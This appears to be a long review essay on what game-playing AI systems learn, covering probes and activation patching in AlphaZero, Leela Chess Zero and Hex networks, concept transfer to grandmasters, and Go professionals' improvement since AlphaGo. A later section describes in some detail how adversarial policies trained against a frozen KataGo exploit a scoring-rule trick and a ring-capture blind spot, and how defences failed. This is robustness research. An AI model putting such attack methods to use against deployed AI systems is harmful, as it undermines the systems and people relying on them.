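The most interesting evidence comes from the positions where a probe made its largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore the capture because its search will find it a moment later. AlphaZero's network apparently takes the capture into account straight away. So in these positions, the network seems to track something more useful than a rough copy of the human formula.

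AlphaZero's choice of first moves changed in the opposite direction from that of human players. In the 135 recorded games from 1400 to 1800 in McGrath and colleagues' sample, White nearly always opened with 1.e4, and players tried more first moves as the centuries passed. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves equally likely and came to favor some of them during training. Measured in bits, where 0 means that everyone plays the same move, human variety rose from 0.33 to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero's fell from 4.32 to about 3.

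Separate training runs also led to different opening preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs strongly favoured a traditional pawn move for Black. The other two favoured the Berlin defence, which people long considered slightly inferior until Kramnik made it fashionable. Concepts such as material and king safety emerged in a similar way each time, so they may come from the game itself, but some opening preferences seem to be due to chance.

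### What a probe can't settle

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. Stockfish's formula is only one way to define king safety, and another program or a grandmaster would score many positions differently. There is no threshold of r² above which a concept counts as present. A low r² can also be misleading, because the network may spread a concept over more activations than the probe is allowed to use.

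A probe may score high because the network represents something that is merely correlated with the concept. For example, kings tend to be safer once the queens are off the board, so a probe could partly predict king safety from a network that only tracked queens. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out if the correlation holds there too.

Even a perfectly accurate probe would show only that the information is present, and the network might never use it to choose a move. This is the main objection to probing, and probes alone can't answer it. One response is to test whether the program plays the way a program with the concept would.

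### Hex: who had the idea first?

Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this for Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022). In Hex, players take turns filling six-sided cells. Black tries to build a chain from top to bottom and White from left to right. There are no captures or draws. The researchers examined networks that another researcher, Jones, had trained with AlphaZero's method on a 9-by-9 board.

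They chose nine patterns that Hex players teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces don't touch but have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces. Another pattern, the dead cell, is an empty cell that can't affect the result no matter who fills it, so a good player leaves it alone.

For each pattern, the team generated 2,500 boards and trained probes to tell boards with the pattern from boards without it. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns, so only accuracy above the control counted. They also built 100 test boards per pattern to check whether the program responded correctly. On a bridge board, for example, the opponent plays into the bridge, and the program loses the game unless it fills the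 other cell.

By the end of training, the networks encoded the connecting patterns, and the program could use all of them to win. Dead cells were harder to detect with probes, and the finished program still made pointless moves in about 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suspect this is because wasted moves didn't change the result, which would fit an objective that rewards only winning.

Probes detected a pattern best in the network's final layers when completing it would win the game at once, and in the middle layers when completing it would only help later.

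The full program, with its tree search, began to pass the tests before the policy network could pass them alone and before the probes became more accurate. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers concepts, which the network then absorbs by learning to imitate the search. But the search could pass these tests without a concept. A wrong reply loses quickly, so the search can find the right one on each board by trying the moves, without anything that stands for bridges in general. The network has to give good moves without trying them out, so it needs to rely on something the boards have in common. If the program has a concept of a bridge anywhere, it is more likely to be in the network.

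The network also had to learn the board's layout, because it received the cells as a plain list that didn't show which ones touch. By the fifteenth of 20 saved versions, the parameters of its first layer grouped each cell almost perfectly with its real neighbours. The network learned this layout at about the same time as the patterns.

Good play on the test boards still doesn't prove that the network relied on what the probes had found. All the tests involve stopping an opponent who is about to win, and a network might have learned to do that in some more general way. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for cause and effect. That requires changing a network's internal state and seeing whether its moves change, as researchers did with Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

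### Changing the network and watching its moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind on a strong chess network. It tested whether the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program built on AlphaZero's method, works out future moves when choosing its next one. A human player might give up a knight because it allows checkmate a move later. A network could find the same sacrifice by working out the mate, or just because sacrifices in that kind of position tend to succeed.

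The researchers switched off Leela's tree search and studied its policy network alone, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. This network was trained on games that an earlier Leela network had played with search. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads move information between squares.

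In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should have some internal sign of the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move, and h4 is a natural place to look for it.

The team used a method called activation patching. They made a second version of each position with one small change, such as an extra piece. They picked changes that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's, so that the difference would involve something subtle. They ran both versions through Leela, then ran the original again with the activations for one square in one layer replaced by those from the changed version.

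In the middle layers, the square where the follow-up move lands, such as h4, was unusually important. Replacing that square's activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The team compared this with the effect of the other squares, leaving out the changed square and the one where the first move lands. The most influential of these 61 squares had an average effect of only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

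Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head often carries the information from the square of the follow-up to the square of the first move. An attention head has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares, and the network recalculates their strengths for each position. Setting the connection between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections together had a much smaller effect.

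Other heads follow the way particular pieces move, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the follow-up was a rook move, for example, the team stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. This should keep the network from working out what the rook would do there. Blocking the heads for the right kind of piece cut the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

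A probe predicted the follow-up move's destination square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters.

Together these results answer the objection to probing, at least for future moves, because the information is in the network and damaging it changes the move. But Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles where looking ahead was likely. They started with 900,000 and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the unfiltered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker when the squares differed. So the experiment shows that Leela's network sometimes looks ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

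### Planning or pattern matching?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network for moves further ahead. He found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, which are the fifth and seventh when the opponent's moves are counted too. The traces were fainter for later moves, and the fourth move seemed to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

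He also tested whether the network considers more than one line of play, which Jenner and colleagues had left open. He took 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which Leela gave about equal probability. When he disturbed the square of the follow-up move in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other, just as a human player would switch plans after finding a flaw in one.

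Even so, Cruz says he can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and his results give some support to both. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it comes at the start of the line or several moves later, which looks like a general method. But it responds strongly to some arrangements and barely to others. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while a different head is more active when it doesn't. These divisions look more like a set of specialised tricks, because a general planning procedure would not obviously need them.

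In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence what the system does. They applied this definition to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

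This network did not learn by self-play, since Sokoban has no opponent. It is still a useful comparison because it had no search to imitate and no built-in model of what its moves would do. AlphaZero and Leela learn to imitate the results of a tree search, so a sceptic could say that any look-ahead in their networks is a compressed copy of a procedure that people wrote.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw puzzle. Together, their predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch the network extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In one puzzle, it first planned an obvious route that was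 blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. By changing the internal plan, the researchers could steer the network into carrying out a different one.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how planned paths spread across the activations of a similar network. After the network failed to solve a level, the researchers altered its parameters so that the path could travel further without fading, and the network then solved the level.

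The Sokoban network plans, by the definition that Bush and colleagues use. The evidence that Leela plans is less complete. Leela represents future moves, these affect its choice, and it weighs at least some alternatives, but researchers in these studies have not observed it building a line of play and revising it. All this counts as pattern matching only if the term includes patterns that represent moves not yet played and that lose their effect when researchers disturb them, which are very different from memorised positions.

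### Answers that the network finds and then drops

The most important qualification so far comes from Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They studied the same version of Leela as Jenner and colleagues, but looked at puzzles that it got wrong. Leela normally turns its activations into move probabilities only after all 15 layers. Sandmann and colleagues did this after each layer, to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there.

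In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in a middle or late layer but no longer did in its final output. The team calls these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them. Nearly half end in checkmate, and 87% involve a sacrifice. In about two thirds, the network's final move was a quiet one that neither captured a piece nor gave check.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments to check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, and found the same signs of future moves as before. Probes could identify the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one example, removing the single connection in the attention head cut the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. So look-ahead still made the right move more likely, but something else outweighed its effect.

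They suspected a general preference for safe play. Using Stockfish's formulas, they measured what kinds of moves each layer favoured. The early and middle layers tended to favour attack, while the late ones put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The team then altered the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the best version of this change made the network solve 519 that it had failed and fail 129 that it had solved.

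Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search on the forgotten puzzles to see what labels it would have produced in training. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the right move. Such positions probably never came up in training, but the labels would have pointed to the solution if they had, so the training objective is not to blame. In ordinary games a safe move is usually a good one, and the network kept favoring safe moves in positions where they were wrong.

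The previous section gave the best defence of Kissinger as the idea that small adjustments favour whatever usually predicts the result. The forgotten puzzles support it in part. Leela's network contains a method general enough to find a mate it has probably never seen, as well as a habit strong enough to overrule it. (With enough tree search, the full program recovers the forgotten puzzles, so someone who only watched its games might never notice the problem.)

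A newer Leela network shows a similar weakness. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a position where White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8% and another capture 35.8%, which the researchers traced to the weight it put on defensive matters around one of the pawns. This is a single position, but the evidence comes from a different network and method.

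That method also deals with a weakness of probes, which can only find concepts that someone has thought to look for. Lin and colleagues started without a list of concepts. They trained a second set of components to reproduce each layer's calculations with only a few units active at a time, then looked at what made each unit respond. Three chess players rated how consistently each unit responded to the same sort of thing, without knowing whether it was one of the new units or one of the network's original ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the new units scored about 4 and the original ones about 2.

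The team also checked some of their interpretations with rules. One unit responded only to the opponent's knights. Another responded mostly to squares that the player's bishop could reach. Of its responses, 98.7% were to such squares, and it responded to 85.8% of all such squares. A unit for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen fitted its description much less well. Only 67% of its responses were to such threats, and it responded to just 10% of them. Lin and colleagues think this is partly because the network divides one human idea among several narrower units. If so, the network has concepts in this area, but they don't match the words that chess players use.

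King safety has passed the first test more clearly than the second. Sandmann and colleagues could make the network give king safety less weight, but they found the change by calculating which activations would lead to less cautious moves. Such a change will affect caution whether or not the network has a distinct internal state for king safety. A stricter form of the second test would alter only the activations that a probe uses to detect king safety. McGrath and colleagues considered this kind of intervention and warned that it might put the network into a state that never occurs in a real game, and that its later layers could then produce nonsense.

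## Can people learn new ideas from such a system?

Kissinger wrote that AlphaGo won with moves that no human had thought of. He asked whether these were "beyond the capacity of the human brain" or whether people could learn them now that they had seen them. His question is close to the last of the five tests, which is whether someone else can learn a concept from the system.

The most famous of these moves is the 37th of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo, part of which had been trained to predict human moves, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) quotes Lee as saying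 that AlphaGo's play as a whole made him "question human creativity" and wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones.

A player can copy a move like this without understanding it, but someone who has learned the idea behind it should find other moves that use it in positions they have never seen.

### Finding ideas that people don't have

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters. Probing starts from a human concept and looks for it in the network. Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that people didn't have yet, so they started from AlphaZero's search instead.

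In any position, the search explores one line of play that it ends up preferring and many others that it rates lower. The team assumed that there is usually a reason for the preference, such as more active pieces, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They call this direction a concept vector. To find one, they looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

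Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) for those after t moves of a weaker line. Suppose a network had only three activations, and at some step they were (3, 1, 4) in the preferred line and (1, 2, 4) in the weaker one. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 3 and 1, so it passes. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives 1 and 2, so it fails. Among the vectors that pass, the computer picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (A vector made up only of zeros would pass the condition as written, so a working version also needs a margin between the two scores.)

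A layer has thousands of activations, so a single pair of lines would leave far too many candidates. The team therefore added other weaker lines, including some that branch off from the preferred line a few moves later. When the point of a plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that scored about equally in the search, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

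The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept only those where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They did this to favour ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, since both versions would already have learned basic ideas.

### Two filters

Many of the resulting vectors were useless, for example because they fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues first checked whether another network could learn from them. For each vector, they collected other positions where it separated the preferred line from a weaker one. They took an early saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained this student on some of the positions, using the finished program's move probabilities as labels, and tested it on the rest.

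Students trained on positions sharing a concept improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

The second filter tested for novelty. The team fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games into the network, and calculated a set of basic directions for each collection. They then approximated each concept vector as closely as possible with each set separately. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors.

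That measures what turns up in games, which is not quite what players know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass as new. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, but argue that an idea can still be new if it applies familiar principles in positions where players wouldn't expect them.

In one of their puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece towards the centre. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's king now has a weakness in front of it. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count this trades nine points for six, yet White stands better. If the pawn were not on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

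Chess players have long known about provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen. It is unusual to combine the two, with the sacrifice bringing a long-term advantage rather than an immediate gain.

### Four grandmasters

The human test involved four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

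| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Across the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Given that split, and because results change by whole puzzles, the ordinary calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may well be real, but the evidence that it isn't due to chance is weaker than the published figure suggests.

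A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The team split the puzzles at random between the first and last phases, but with only four per concept, the later ones may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned something much more general, such as to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time.

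The student networks had a control group, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters did not. A similar group of grandmasters, who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before solving the same final puzzles, would show whether the concept vectors made any difference. Without one, the experiment shows that four of the best players in the world found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its play, but not that they learned the particular concepts the researchers found in the network. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that larger ones are needed.

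It's also hard to say what the concepts are. The team describes the one behind the bishop puzzle as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit that it may not be clear what its examples have in common. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. That fits the view that a concept is an ability that a person can have without being able to define it, but two puzzles are very little evidence.

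Schut and colleagues suggest two reasons why AlphaZero's chess differs from human chess. First, people have habits about which ideas matter in which positions, whereas AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Second, their aims differ. The paper describes AlphaZero as trained to play "optimally rather than competitively", while human players may take advantage of an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. This fits awkwardly with Kissinger's contrast between people with many purposes and a machine whose only aim is to win, because here the humans adapt their play to beat a particular opponent.

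### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data, because thousands of professionals' games from before and after 2016 survive. Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They measured the quality of each move with KataGo:

quality = 100 − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the human's move)

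If KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning with its own move and 52% with the human's, the human's move scores 97. This measure treats KataGo's estimates as correct, which is reasonable for comparing humans, since KataGo is much stronger than any of them.

Move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Moves also became more original. For each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in earlier games in their database, and subtracted its number from 60. A game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 scores 50. New sequences get harder to find as the database grows, so the score should fall over time, but it jumped after AlphaGo.

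Shin and colleagues then compared these first original moves with all other moves. Before AlphaGo, the original moves scored about 0.61 points lower, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the other moves improved by about 0.60 points and the original ones by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. Players were also making their first original move earlier in the game.

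### Did they just memorise?

The obvious objection is that professionals memorised the computer's openings. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the database, yet quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
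- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorised sequence should run out. These replies improved too.
- They measured originality using only moves that KataGo would not have chosen, and found the same jump.
- They added 600,000 moves from computer games to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copied computer moves would no longer count as original. The trend hardly changed.

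These results make it unlikely that players only copied KataGo's first choices. They are weaker evidence against broader kinds of memorisation. A player may have learned a good computer move that KataGo ranks second, or studied the best answers to common mistakes. And because josekis usually take place in one corner, a player can follow a memorised sequence there even when the board as a whole is new.

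A comparison over time also can't show by itself that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of computers' effects on top players, describes a natural experiment. It reports that Korean professionals who had no access to the new programs during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Soldiers may also have had less time for Go, but this comparison is still better evidence of cause than the date of AlphaGo's victory. The review also cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

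Professionals' style changed along with the quality of their moves, though perhaps not only because of AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They added a stone at a random point, had KataGo predict again who would own each area, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. They combined these links into a single number called tension, which is high when one move could affect several fights at once.

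In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Among today's players, tension falls as rank rises, and beginners create a lot of it with messy local fights, so better play in general doesn't explain the increase. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI to leave more of the board unsettled.

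The early start is a problem for that explanation. Cerioli and colleagues link it to programs such as Crazy Stone, but Go programs in 2008 were still much weaker than professionals, so it isn't obvious why professionals would have adopted their style. Other findings also count against simple imitation. For instance, professionals now play slightly closer to the previous move than they used to, while the engines in computer tournaments play further away. Cerioli and colleagues also warn that learners may passively copy AI moves and leave the reasoning to the machine.

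### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, 2026

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul marking ten years since AlphaGo's victory over Lee. He had a two-stone handicap, so he began each game with two extra stones on the board. According to The Korea Times, this advantage was worth about 18.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning at the start of the third game was 99%. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible.

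| Game | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin Jin-seo won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin Jin-seo won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin Jin-seo's estimated chance of winning the first game was briefly above 99%, until he made a serious mistake in the lower right corner, according to *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, in the International Business Times. In the third game, it never fell below 95%. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds.

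The second game shows most clearly what Shin Jin-seo had learned from AI. KataGo opened with a long, complicated joseki that came into Go after AlphaGo, in which a single wrong move can ruin a position. Shin Jin-seo followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, Korea JoongAng Daily reports, by which time a quarter of the board was settled and there was less room for complications. This may have been memorisation, though it went far beyond the twentieth move, after which Shin and colleagues considered it practically impossible to memorise the best play.

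The rest of the game is harder to explain that way. He had planned to avoid fighting, but at move 102 he cut a large white group in two and won the battle that followed. No opening study could have prepared him for that position, and he chose to fight partly because he saw that he had enough time left to calculate.

Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, attributed the result to ten years of training with AI. Without it, he said, winning even with a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. This is an expert's judgement that nobody can test, because the professionals of 2016 can't play today's KataGo. Shin Jin-seo had also spent months studying this particular opponent, and he saw its avoidance of desperate risks as a weakness. He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones.

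## Where does a winning program's knowledge fail?

A match shows how well a program plays in positions it helped to bring about, but much less about how it plays in legal positions that strong players rarely reach. Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that can come up in legal play.

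A champion has been compared to a fighter who is unbeatable on open savanna and useless in the jungle, but can always make the fight happen on the savanna. This fighter never loses, so nobody could discover the weakness from the results. In self-play, a program trains on positions that its own moves lead to. Because the objective rewards only winning, the program earns the same reward for steering away from a kind of position it misjudges as for learning to judge it.

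The two more demanding tests of the five for having a concept are whether it holds in rare cases and whether the system can reuse it in a new task. To apply them, someone has to take the program outside the conditions it trained in by playing against it in a strange way, setting up an unusual position or changing the rules.

### A ring of stones

In Go, the empty points next to a group of stones are called its liberties. Players keep counting them because a group that loses its last liberty comes off the board. A group can have any shape, including a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent can still capture the ring by filling every liberty, inside and outside.

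KataGo often fails to predict this. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues discovered the weakness by training a second program only to beat KataGo, as they describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The second program started with random network parameters, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own turns. In ordinary self-play, a program's tree search assumes that the opponent will move as the program itself would. The second program's search instead took the opponent's moves from KataGo's network. The team could run that network on any position, but they didn't use its parameters.

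A network with random parameters would lose every game against KataGo, so training began against early saved versions of it. Whenever the network was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to one with more search.

The first opponent trained this way won by a trick at the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the rules KataGo trained on, a player gets no points for an empty area while enemy stones remain in it, even if those stones cannot be saved. The opponent left such stones in KataGo's area. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the opponent then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. This looks more like a failure to handle a scoring rule than a mistake about which stones are alive. The team stopped the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no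 longer change the result, and then trained another opponent.

The new opponent found the ring. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and it often notices the danger only one move before the capture. The opponent also beat KataGo without the ban on early passing, and its success depended on how many simulations KataGo ran per move:

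| KataGo's simulations per move | Opponent's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it runs 4,096 simulations per move. Searching longer helps but isn't a practical fix, because ten million simulations take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

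The opponent needed about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. It is otherwise a very weak player, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo beats professionals, so the opponent can't be beating KataGo through general strength.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then played the same strategy without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo had two extra stones in his match against KataGo, and a professional with nine would beat practically any opponent.

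The weakness isn't specific to KataGo. The trained opponent also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. It won these few games even though it loses to amateurs, had never played either program before, and kept wrongly predicting that they would move like KataGo. People who play the attack by hand have beaten both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. KataGo's extra training targets, such as who will own each point, are unlikely to be the cause, because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo follow AlphaZero's method more closely. The same paper cites work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero. It won 90% of games against the network alone and 65% when AlphaZero ran 800 simulations.

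KataGo therefore fails the test of rare cases for one of the most basic ideas in Go, whether a group is safe. Judging a ring takes only the ordinary rule about liberties, and a beginner who counts them can see the capture coming. But KataGo judges other groups well enough to beat everyone who doesn't aim for a ring, so it has some idea of which groups are safe. On the view that a concept is an ability, KataGo has most of the ability but lacks a part that a human player would have.

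### Three attempts at a defence

Large rings rarely matter in KataGo's games against itself, so they may have affected the gradient too little for training to correct the mistake. If rarity is the only cause, training on more large rings should fix it.

KataGo's developers tried this first, starting 0.08% of its self-play games from December 2022 in positions where the ring attack was under way. The original opponent then almost never won. But after further training against the new KataGo, it was still using rings and won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 simulations per move.

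Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence more thoroughly and added two of their own. They began with KataGo networks that had received more than twice as much training on ring positions. An opponent with a new version of the ring beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games. Another, which built larger and longer rings, beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even though KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

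A third opponent found a different weakness by setting up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones and needed to take one back immediately. The recapture was illegal because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo's network has an input that marks such forbidden moves. Even if the recapture had been legal, giving up the stones would have gained KataGo nothing.

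Tseng and colleagues' own first defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games in each round were against an attacker, a far larger share than in the official training. Each new version learned to beat the attackers it had met, given a little search, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 simulations. The team also trained a new attacker outside the arms race, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make new attacks harder when KataGo searched enough.

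Their other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer trained through self-play. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails when a group is large. A transformer can pass information directly between any two parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues estimated that theirs reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 simulations per move. An attacker adapted to it used rings to win 78% of games. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the transformer ran 512 simulations per move.

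| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
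| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Since two very different networks have the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. When a program plays only against itself, its opponent has the same gaps, so it doesn't exploit them. This explains how the mistake survives ordinary training, but not why the defences failed, because by then KataGo had played many attackers that exploited it.

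The failed defences are stronger evidence than the original attack that KataGo hasn't grasped the concept. The versions of the ring differ in details such as the size of the group inside it. A human player barely notices these differences and finds every version equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had seen and then lost to the next one, as one would expect if it was learning particular shapes rather than the rule that covers them all. It may simply have seen too few versions. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fix the weakness. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

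### Nim and the nim-sum

Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, so it's hard to measure how far a Go program is from being an expert. Nim doesn't have this problem. Two players take turns choosing one of several heaps and removing one or more counters from it. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

A short calculation gives the best move in every position. The player writes the size of each heap in binary, where the columns stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, and counts the ones in each column. A column with an odd number of ones gets a 1 and a column with an even number gets a 0. The result is the nim-sum. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, it works out like this:

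| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

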